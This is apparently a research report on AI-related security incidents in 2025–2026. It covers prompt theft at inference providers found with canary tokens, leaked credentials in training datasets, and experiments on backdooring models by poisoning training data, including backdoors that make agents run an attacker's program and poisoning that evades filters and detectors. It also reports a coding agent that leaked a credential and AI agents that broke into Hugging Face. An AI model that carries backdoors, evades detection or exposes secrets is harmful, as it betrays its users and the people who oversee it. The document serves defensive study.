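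Employees hand over some of this material themselves. Verizon examined cases where monitoring software detected staff sending data to unapproved AI services. Source code was the most common type of data sent, and 3.2% of the violations involved research or technical documents. If such a document later leaks from the AI provider, the company may mistakenly search its own systems for an intruder.

### AI-assisted credential theft

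Intruders have also begun to use AI to find credentials. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals credentials and checks whether the infected computer has AI command-line tools installed. If so, it uses prewritten prompts to make them search for configuration files.

Attacks by AI agents can be much faster. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers this kind of activity up to November 2026, describes one case in which attackers using AI collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. In another, they gathered more than 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers in ten days, an average of more than three a minute.

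Speed alone doesn't show how much AI contributed. The thieves who copied Cloudflare's support cases needed about three minutes, and the malicious TanStack packages collected keys from many machines without a person directing each step. Ordinary scripts can do this when every target stores its keys in the same place. AI agents should make the most difference where the targets vary, since an agent can read an unfamiliar configuration and decide what to try next. A total of 50,000 logins also doesn't show how many still worked or what they opened.

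Both of these operations took less time than Mandiant's 14-day median for noticing an intruder. When Grafana Labs replaced its credentials after the TanStack attack, an attacker used the one it missed within days. A company that loses thousands of credentials in an afternoon has far more to replace, and its staff may not know which systems some of them belong to.

The annual reports are less alarming about AI, but their breach data end in 2025. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI." Verizon reached a similar view after studying 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user asked for help with about 15 attack techniques. Most of these were familiar, and fewer than 2.5% were rare, meaning at most one known program used them. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly speeding up attacks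 that defenders could already recognise, but warned that this conclusion might soon be out of date. Both reports came out before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before the cases in Google's November update.

### What the counts miss

Incident responders see only the break-ins that somebody noticed and paid them to investigate. In 2025, 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's cases discovered the intrusion themselves. An outside party, such as the police or a security company, told another 34%, and the attackers told the remaining 14%, usually in a ransom note. An intruder who copies a training set for their own use has no reason to send a note, so the data probably greatly undercount such thefts.

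Stolen computing is easier to notice than copied data because it appears on a bill, and the victim has a good reason to contact the provider to get the charges cancelled. Copying a bucket of traces may add only a small data transfer charge that nobody looks at. If a thief uses one key for both, the company may notice the bill, replace the key and never check what else it gave access to. The number of known LLMjacking cases is therefore weak evidence of whether thieves prefer computing to data.

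Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure of data is confirmed. A thief who runs up a $1 million bill but reads no data has therefore caused an incident but not a breach. Unconfirmed data theft doesn't count as a breach either, so a company with poor logs may lose data, the more serious loss, without adding to the breach total.

Mandiant and Verizon charge for investigations, Sysdig sells cloud security software, and Google sells security services and access to models. These companies therefore have a reason to publicise the largest bills, and much of the press coverage led with the figure of $1 million. This is a weaker reason to doubt the bills themselves, because victims can check them against their own records. Mandiant and Verizon also reported falls in the share of breaches that began with stolen credentials, which a company would be unlikely to invent to sell password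 protection.

Corporate filings fill few of the gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents in three public databases with the reports that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after the event, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in either filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

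Allmendinger and colleagues grouped security flaws with other system failures. Companies had disclosed the type of risk for 67% of the incidents in that group, a higher share than for most subjects. But a filing could count as disclosure even if it only warned that such an incident might happen, so an investor could read it without learning that the company had already suffered an attack on its AI. Almost half of the valid matches the researchers checked relied on a general sentence about the company's AI, and only 1% of all the incidents led to a change in the filing that referred to the incident itself.

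The study covers harmful AI incidents of every kind, including a chatbot that told a student to die, so its percentages don't apply directly to data breaches. It also draws its incidents from a public database. If nobody noticed that a training set had been copied, the incident would appear in neither that database nor the company's filings.

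## Scans and planted credentials that reveal unreported leaks

Researchers can find some leaks that companies have missed. They can plant fake credentials in a system and wait for someone to use them, or search public material for real credentials and check which ones still work.

### Fake credentials in two million prompts

HD Moore, the chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) that his team hid canary tokens in about two million prompts. These are fake credentials or links, planted so that any use of them reveals a leak. The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026 and found signs of intruders at three providers. It also found sellers and an AI laboratory using the contents of prompts without any break-in.

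The team planted Amazon cloud keys, passwords for remote machines, unique web links and references to private code repositories in AI prompts, according to Faisal's *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (2026). The Amazon keys were genuine, but they opened empty accounts that logged every request. The team put each secret in one prompt and sent that prompt once, to one provider. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that when someone tried a key, the team could look up which prompt it came from, along with the model, gateway and privacy setting.

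A prompt may pass through several companies on its way to a model, so knowing the prompt doesn't always identify the company that leaked it. The team therefore traced about 2,000 routes. Each request contained a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. The team also sent requests with small deliberate faults. A gateway that receives an error from the next company wraps it in its own error message, so the final message shows the chain of companies behind it. Several hundred of the routes included a system the team could not identify.

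### Intruders at three inference providers

None of the three providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them, so Verizon's and Mandiant's figures could not have included these break-ins before then. The earliest began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

The largest theft involved a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The team had sent each key in a single request to the same provider during a few short periods in late October. The thief took every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived, not somewhere deeper in the provider's systems. KBY Technologies points out that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. Theft from a log of all incoming requests, including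 rejected ones, could have produced the same pattern.

The difference matters to customers who ask for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store their prompts and outputs. If the provider keeps that promise, its logs won't contain those customers' prompts, but an intruder can still copy the prompts as they arrive. In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests had the zero-retention setting.

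The thief tried some of the keys within hours. They listed the accounts' storage buckets and searched the Amazon services where companies keep secrets. They also tried to switch on AI models, create keys for those models and add users so they could return. In all, they sent Amazon tens of thousands of requests. Sysdig had seen LLMjacking thieves switch on models in the same way, so the thief may have wanted to resell access. The search for secrets is weaker evidence of motive, because almost any thief would do it.

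Secrets from two of the providers turned up almost immediately on the same rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both. On 1 November, this attacker began using ARTEX, an AI-driven security-testing program, but only to confirm that the stolen keys still worked.

Real customers' prompts went through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that thieves copied those too. The late October case supports this because the thief copied every planted request, which would be unlikely if they were picking out prompts one at a time.

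More than three providers may have been breached. A thief who wants source code or business plans has no reason to try an Amazon key found alongside them, and a careful thief might leave the key alone in case it is bait. The lack of an alarm at the other providers is therefore only weak evidence that nobody was stealing prompts there.

### Prompts read without a break-in

Some of the people who used the planted secrets got them as sellers on a marketplace for AI models, without breaking into anything. The marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that some sellers had turned on logging and were collecting customers' prompts. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them, then tried several of the planted Amazon keys from the same machine.

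The researchers had sent one of those keys through a different gateway, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The key alone would have made this look like a break-in at the gateway. The gateway's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

To distinguish intruders from dishonest sellers, Dragos relied heavily on how people used the secrets. A rented server that tests keys from two providers at once suggests an intruder, while someone typing passwords at home suggests a small seller reading a log. These inferences are reasonable, but an intruder could also work from home.

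The Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts that the team sent to its models between July and October. For prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds. The program that opened these links also opened links from prompts sent to American companies hosting the laboratory's models, so at least some of that traffic was going back to the laboratory. Another program tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in prompts, but only when the prompts went to this laboratory's models. If a shared gateway had leaked the repository names, prompts to other models would probably have led to similar attempts.

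An automatic visit to a link doesn't show that a person read the prompt. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article from the news site anoni.net, the Chinese developer MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes where it has confirmed the problem and deleted the links from its logs. Apart from these visits, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached outsiders.

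Automatic visits can't explain one event in Dragos's findings. Twenty-four days after the team sent a prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so someone had kept the full link for more than three weeks. Dragos concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the whole prompt. But if the provider was MiniMax, which Dragos has not said, the company's log of links would have been enough. The people in the chat may have been staff investigating Dragos's complaint.

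A large American provider also kept visiting a planted link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has an obvious reason to open a link once, but its reason for returning for so long is less clear.

### OpenRouter's removals

OpenRouter, a gateway to many inference providers, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model, so a provider that hosts many models has many endpoints. OpenRouter also notified all potentially affected customers and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

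OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so the total is not a count of broken promises. According to KBY Technologies, neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three dropped providers are the same three where Dragos found intruders. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the providers it dropped. OpenRouter warned its own customers, but people who use the same providers directly or through another gateway may not know that their prompts were at risk.

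OpenRouter now plans to run tests like Dragos's continuously. It is also checking whether providers forward requests to other companies, and it will restore an endpoint to the zero-retention list only after validation. These steps suggest it had relied largely on providers' own statements about what they stored.

Even a provider that follows the policy may keep some data. OpenRouter defines zero data retention as "no routine storage" of prompts or responses after processing. It makes an exception for content that its screening flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it may keep for human review.

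### A leak with a known source

OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from three inference providers, Novita, Phala and Together AI. Novita confirmed that some requests for MiniMax's models had been forwarded to MiniMax's own service. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) concerns a leak of customers' prompts from June and July, and in this case the company found the source.

Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that Together AI had collected samples of requests to three models for software testing, mostly on four days between 24 June and 14 July, and kept them in a private Hugging Face repository. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects then included a credential for that repository in the public code. The company caught the mistake through automatic scanning and reversed the change, but someone had already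 taken the credential and used it to download the samples. They searched the samples for other credentials and tried the ones they found, including five that were Dragos's canary tokens.

A canary token shows that someone read a prompt, but not which copy they read. Dragos could see that someone had used its five tokens, which could have pointed to an intruder on the servers that run the models. Together AI's own records established that the thief had downloaded the prompts from another company's storage service. Together AI may be one of the three breached providers in Dragos's report, since its dates are close to those of the earliest break-in, but Dragos has not named them.

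Together AI is still reviewing whether the thief also found customers' real credentials. That is quite possible because the samples came from ordinary use of the service and Cursor's stored traces had contained unredacted credentials.

### Working credentials in public training data

Scans can find credentials that have been public for years, whereas canary tokens reveal only leaks that happen after someone plants them. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes a search by Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, the secret-finding program that the Drift thieves also used. The company set out to scan all of the roughly 815,000 public datasets on Hugging Face. It converted 187 million files into plain text, ran TruffleHog on them, and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

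The company confirmed that a credential worked by checking it with the service that issued it. This check excluded expired keys and strings that only looked like keys. The total is probably somewhat low, because the scan finished cleanly on only about 670,000 of the datasets.

Fewer than 1% of the datasets contained a working credential, but those that did include some of the best-known collections for training open models. The Stack (a large collection of source code) and its copies contained 51,571 working credentials. The Dolma collections, from the research institute AllenAI, contained 28,110.

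| Kind of credential | Number that worked | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Keys to AI providers | 11,496 | Running models at the owner's expense |
| Database logins | 8,594 | Connecting to an online database |
| Google Cloud service-account keys | 8,557 | Acting as a program in one of 3,811 cloud projects |
| Slack tokens and Mailgun keys | 5,885 | Connecting to a company's chat or sending email in its name |
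| Amazon cloud keys | 3,343 | Listing storage buckets, in 907 cases |
| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | Changing models or datasets, in 237 cases |
| GitHub tokens | 349 | Changing source code, in 223 cases |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Publishing container images |

These rows add up to about 39,000, less than a fifth of the total, so the total is a poor guide to the danger. Many of the credentials in the table would also be of little use to an attacker. The database names suggest that most belonged to tutorials and side projects. Among the databases running on MongoDB, a popular database program, the median held only 2.8 megabytes, though the largest held almost 618 gigabytes. Truffle Security found no working keys for npm or PyPI, the registries that attackers used in the TanStack and LiteLLM cases.

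Ayrey claims that one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information about roughly 3.7% of the world's population, or some 300 million people. He is saving the details for a later report. Truffle Security says it looked only at metadata, such as the size of a database, and read no stored records, so the estimate presumably relies on indirect evidence.

Ayrey also estimates that thieves could charge at least $920,000 a year to the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the datasets. Both companies let a new paying customer spend $100 a month by default, which comes to $921,600 a year for all 768 keys. The real cost could be lower, although Ayrey calls his estimate a floor. A key may still work when its account has no money left, and an owner who sees strange charges will probably cancel the key well before the year is over. The cost could also be much higher, since some established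 accounts can spend thousands of dollars a month.

Most of the credentials first leaked somewhere else, such as a web page or a public code repository, and entered a dataset when someone collected text from there. Other people then copied or filtered that dataset to make new ones, so 44% of the credentials appear in more than one dataset. One key to Infura, a service for blockchain software, appears in 1,131 datasets. Someone had pasted it into a ChatGPT conversation that later became part of WildChat, a public collection of chats. A working Amazon key belonging to a Brazilian lending company reached the datasets similarly, through a different collection of chats.

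Most owners have never heard of the datasets that contain copies of their credentials, so they are unlikely to find them. Publishers sometimes expose their own credentials too. Of the Hugging Face tokens that Truffle Security could trace, 63 belonged to the people or organisations that published the dataset, while about 700 came from text that someone else had collected. The 237 tokens with write access are especially worrying for AI pipelines because a thief could use them to replace a model or add poisoned training data. The scan does not show that anyone did this.

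Outsiders can't run the same scan on the private datasets used to train ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic may have removed credentials beforehand, but public evidence can't confirm this.

### Passwords saved by a coding agent

AI coding tools can also put credentials into public code without the developer noticing. When Claude Code asks a developer to approve a command, the developer can choose "don't ask again," which saves the approval in a settings file. If the command contains a password, the password can end up in that file, and the developer may later publish the file with the rest of the project.

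Smith (2026) reports in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets of this kind in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords, API keys and credentials for remote machines. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), 1,122 were in local settings files. Another 1,160 were in shared settings files, saved conversations with the agent, or the projects' histories. A project's history keeps earlier versions of its files, so a password may remain public after a developer deletes the settings file that contained it.

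At Together AI, the coding agent itself put a credential into public code. In Apiiro's cases, the developer approved the command but probably didn't realise that approving it would also save the password.

### How quickly thieves try exposed keys

Truffle Security's and Apiiro's counts of exposed credentials don't show how many of those credentials thieves had found, but experiments with planted keys show how quickly thieves can act. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test in which the security company leaked working Amazon keys with limited permissions. On average, someone first tried a key 17 minutes after the leak, and the fastest attempt came after nine minutes.

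hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes an even quicker response on a group of honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. Over six days, visitors from six machines in Google's cloud took 53 fake Amazon keys. They tried each one within ten seconds on the cheapest model in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The visitors' software gave its name as GrokBot to pass as a web crawler.

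Entro measured its 17 minutes from the leak, so they include the time it took someone to find the key. hrbrmstr measured its ten seconds from the theft, which suggests that software tests a key as soon as it has one. Trying the cheapest model makes sense for someone who only wants to know whether a key works, which LLMjacking sellers check before they offer access.

The planted keys were in places that thieves already search. A key buried in a training set may last much longer before a thief finds it, because the thief must first download and search the data. The expense may not be enough to deter them. According to Ayrey, the entire 7.6-petabyte scan cost less than the charges a single AI key with the highest spending limit could run up in a month, and a thief could search just The Stack for far less.

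## Controlled experiments on tampering with training data

Researchers have poisoned training data and tested the resulting models to learn how much harm a thief could do with write access like that granted by the 237 Hugging Face tokens. Most of these experiments implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

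Some experiments poison pretraining data, the huge body of text that a model first learns from, much of it from the web. Others poison fine-tuning data, a much smaller set of examples that developers use to train the model further. An intruder who can write to the storage bucket that holds either kind of data could alter it.

### About 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained the largest on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text, not credentials). The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish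 whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's.

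Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length, and larger datasets would require even more. By contrast, 250 documents are roughly two megabytes of text, which someone with write access could upload in seconds. A bigger dataset doesn't protect the company, and it makes the poisoned documents harder to find. If the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, someone who reads 10,000 documents at random from the dataset has less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

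The fixed number gives defenders a target. Since 100 documents were too few, a filter that removed 150 of the 250 might be enough. But an attacker who expects a filter can add 2,500 documents, and the filter would then have to remove 96% of them to leave only 100.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. In one test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German after the trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. They note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less. Someone who stole the login of a contractor like those at Mercor might therefore need to change only a few dozen answers.

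The "near-constant" finding applies to the range the researchers tested and may not hold outside it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on its size and how far training has progressed. Anthropic, which took part in the 2025 study, also stresses that the backdoors were simple and the behaviours low-stakes. Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance but gives an attacker no control.

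Later training also weakened these backdoors. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the trigger became much less effective. They could write those examples because they knew what the backdoor did, but a company recovering from a break-in would not know that. Long training on ordinary clean data, which requires no such knowledge, also nearly removed a backdoor from a Llama model.

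### More harmful behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to implant a much more dangerous backdoor, which would make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when the trigger appeared. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each and turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and kept all later training clean.

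They tested two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker putting it there. The table gives the share of prompts for which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

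| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than allowing one, but it is a fair measure for an agent that may encounter the same trigger many times a day. Larger models were more vulnerable, although all three are very small by commercial standards. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size, so a company could not detect this backdoor by comparing test scores before and after a suspected break-in.

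The attack needed about half a million documents, far more text than the gibberish attack. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, the largest agent issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare characters. Those short documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish reliably. The comparison suggests that the amount of text needed to disrupt a model may be too small to make it reliably issue an attacker's command, although the models and triggers differ and the 1.4% comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not try the smaller amounts with the file-path trigger, which might have worked better.

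It is also unclear how well training on clean data removes the effects of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models trained on planted discussions that favoured one name over another. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in models of around a billion parameters, so here it worked better on the larger models. The result may differ from those for backdoors because a general preference needs no trigger. It can show up in any conversation, so fine-tuning has many chances to change it, whereas clean data may never include a backdoor's trigger.

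An intruder can also add too many poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies backdoors in agents that use software tools, again found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded. But when they outnumbered the clean examples, the bad behaviour began to appear without the trigger, which would make it much easier to notice.

### Why adding good data can backfire

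After a break-in, a company might keep a suspect dataset and add plenty of good data to dilute whatever the intruder changed. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can strengthen a backdoor.

In the main experiment, researchers told a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same lists with 100,000 others that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the other prompts. With Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model from Google, the rate rose from zero to 98.7%.

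The effect doesn't depend on a model's ability to pick up German from lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues also trained models on outdated bird names, which can lead a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century. Adding current bird names raised the share of such answers from 8.1% to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B, again only for Michael. In a third test, they used examples of a model cheating on graded tasks when instructed to do whatever passed the grading. Adding honest examples under a normal instruction raised the rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the prompt included the cheating instruction.

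The likely explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The German could be linked to the number lists or to the name Michael, and training tends to link it to the lists because they are more prominent. Ordinary chats contain no number lists, so the German doesn't appear in them. The clean lists contain no German, which rules out the link to lists and leaves the name as the remaining trigger.

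Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The value q runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to about 76%, while adding any amount of unrelated data does not change it. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% is not independent support for the formula.

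Unrelated data would not be a safe remedy either. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. When they replaced only half, the backdoor weakened but survived. After a real break-in, the poisoned examples would probably already be mixed with many more clean ones of the same kind, so the contrast would exist before the company added anything.

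A company that trains a test model on only the suspect files could also wrongly conclude that they are safe. It is safer to restore the dataset from before the break-in and a version of the model that had not yet trained on the altered data. This works only if the company kept such copies and knows when the intruder first got in. If it has no clean copy, it can discard everything added or changed during the intrusion, though it would lose some good data.

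Clarke and colleagues tested only small models, using poisoned data they made themselves, and did not test pretraining. They suggest removing features that identify where an example came from, such as a supplier's template, before mixing data, but they haven't tried this. Removing the names from every example eliminated the German, but a company wouldn't know which feature to remove.

### Searching for the change

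Training-data filters can miss poisoned data even when the defender knows what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, while giving short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the subject.

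The researchers tried 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. The word-frequency filters and AI judges caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when a judge had a full description of the attack. They had caught every example in some simpler attacks. Rewriting every answer with another model helped somewhat, but GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism 44% of the time when asked for its favourite, compared with 64% when the researchers instead removed a random tenth of the data.

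This attack would be hard for someone who can slip in only a few documents, but it would suit an intruder who controls a supplier of training data. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number; 2,000 in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Adding clean data would weaken this poison, but it strengthened the one Clarke and colleagues studied. A company that suspects tampering can't tell in advance which kind of poison it has.

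A company can also examine the finished model. Asking models directly about their preferences raised suspicion in every test of the models with simple poisoning, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. This method worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that detects backdoors without knowing the trigger. It gets a model to repeat fragments of text it has memorised, which often include the poisoned examples, and then checks which fragments cause unusual activity inside the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as one in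 five. Microsoft warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet". It was less effective when the backdoor produced varied output, such as insecure code, which is probably closer to what a serious attacker would want.

Other methods provide only partial information about a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the inner workings of models with known triggers and could tell almost perfectly when a trigger was present. But the internal features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so finding them may not be enough to switch it off.

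Repairing a poisoned model is even less reliable. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested a poisoned search model that made an AI system give worse answers when the trigger was present. On one set of questions, the system scored 54 out of 100 normally and 26 with the trigger. Further training on 27,500 clean examples left a gap of at least 28 points, whether or not part of the model was removed first. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more specialised kind of training that improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models its developers tested.

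### No confirmed case from a breach

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder altering a company's AI model, either directly or through its training data. The experiments show that such tampering is feasible when the attacker can write to the right data and the company then trains on it. Attackers may have little interest in doing this, or they may have done it without anyone noticing.

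Many thieves want quick money, and tampering with software brings it much sooner than tampering with training data. The attackers who altered LiteLLM, TanStack's packages and Cursor's extension all used their write access to go after credentials or control of users' computers. They could start using what they collected within minutes. A poisoned dataset is useful only after the company trains on it and releases the model. That could take months, and the attacker can't be sure that either will happen. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that works from start to finish.

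Some intruders also lacked the access needed for tampering. The key to Cursor's traces, for example, was read-only. Hugging Face's intruder could do much more and apparently did not alter the public models, but AI agents carried out that attack, so it is weak evidence of what human criminals would choose to do.

The possibility that tampering went unnoticed is harder to dismiss. A maintainer caught the tampered Nx Console extension because the marketplace sent an email about an unexpected release. Few companies would get a similar warning if someone added 250 text files to a storage bucket, and standard tests would not reveal the backdoors that Hu and colleagues implanted. Breach notices hardly mention training data, so if a few companies had trained on altered data this year, the public record would probably look the same.

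But an intruder who adds files can leave entries in the storage logs, even if the model seems normal. Investigators with good logs do look for changes, as Mandiant did with the code at Grafana Labs. If thieves often poisoned training data, someone would probably have found a case by now. So for ordinary criminals, who are behind most of the known breaches, a preference for quick money seems the better explanation for the lack of known cases.

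This explanation applies much less to spies, who don't need a quick sale and often go unnoticed for months. A backdoor in a rival's coding agent could be worth a long wait, and a spy would have good reason to alter only a few files.

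## Defences for credentials and access

An intruder needs a credential to poison or copy a dataset, so the same controls protect against both. Google Cloud reports that identity problems gave intruders access in 83% of the break-ins Mandiant handled at cloud and online software services in the second half of 2025. These problems include phishing, dishonest employees, stolen keys and tokens taken from suppliers, and no single control covers all of them.

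### Multi-factor login

Thieves can get around many second factors by tricking someone into typing a one-time code on a fake page. Phishing-resistant login prevents this by replacing the code with a security key or passkey, which uses a stored cryptographic key to sign a fresh challenge from the website at each login. The browser includes the site's address in the signed message, so a signature made on a fake page doesn't work on the real site.

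Any second factor, even a code sent by text message, would probably have stopped the Snowflake thieves from logging in, since they had only passwords. It would not have helped against the Drift thieves, who never logged in as a person.

The best measurement comes from Microsoft, which runs the login service for many companies. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts from April to September 2022. Microsoft can't simply count the compromised accounts, because many victims change their password and tell nobody. Specialists therefore reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions, and the researchers divided the number of confirmed cases by the share of all cases they estimated it to represent. The 1,525 confirmed cases among accounts with multi-factor login became about 59,000, and the 15,195 among accounts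 without it became about 7.1 million. As a share of accounts, that is 0.0079% with multi-factor login and 1.0071% without it, which gives the reduction in risk:

1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.22%

This was not an experiment, and companies that had switched on multi-factor login by 2022 were probably more careful in other ways too, which may explain some of the difference. A second test is less open to this problem because it covered only accounts whose passwords had leaked. Attackers had tried the leaked password on 7,861 accounts with multi-factor login, and the second factor kept them out of 98.6% of those accounts. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's authenticator app. The researchers gave no separate figure for security keys, so the study doesn't measure phishing-resistant login.

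Meyer and colleagues also cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. Microsoft's 99% probably reflects a large volume of crude attempts. Someone who wants a particular company's model weights more closely resembles the targeted attackers in the Google study.

Since 2022, thieves have increasingly avoided the login check. Google Cloud describes criminals who rang help desks, pretended to be employees and persuaded staff to reset the second factor. Others paid contractors for browser records that contained live session tokens. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes attackers whose web page invited people to join a group of language-model users. The page sent victims to the genuine AI service and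 asked them to paste back a block of data containing their access token. A security key would not have protected them, because they were using the real site. Other attackers used an employee's stolen cloud credentials to create new access keys, which work without a second factor.

Multi-factor login also fails if an intruder can write to the database behind it. According to Google Cloud, a North Korean group got into a company's production database, reset the passwords and second factors of several valuable accounts, and withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

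A stolen login session is less useful to a thief than a stolen password because it usually expires much sooner. Some of the stolen Snowflake passwords had worked for years, and very few sessions last that long. Multi-factor login therefore makes most of the passwords in criminals' old collections useless, even though it can't stop someone with a recently stolen session token.

### Short-lived credentials in place of stored keys

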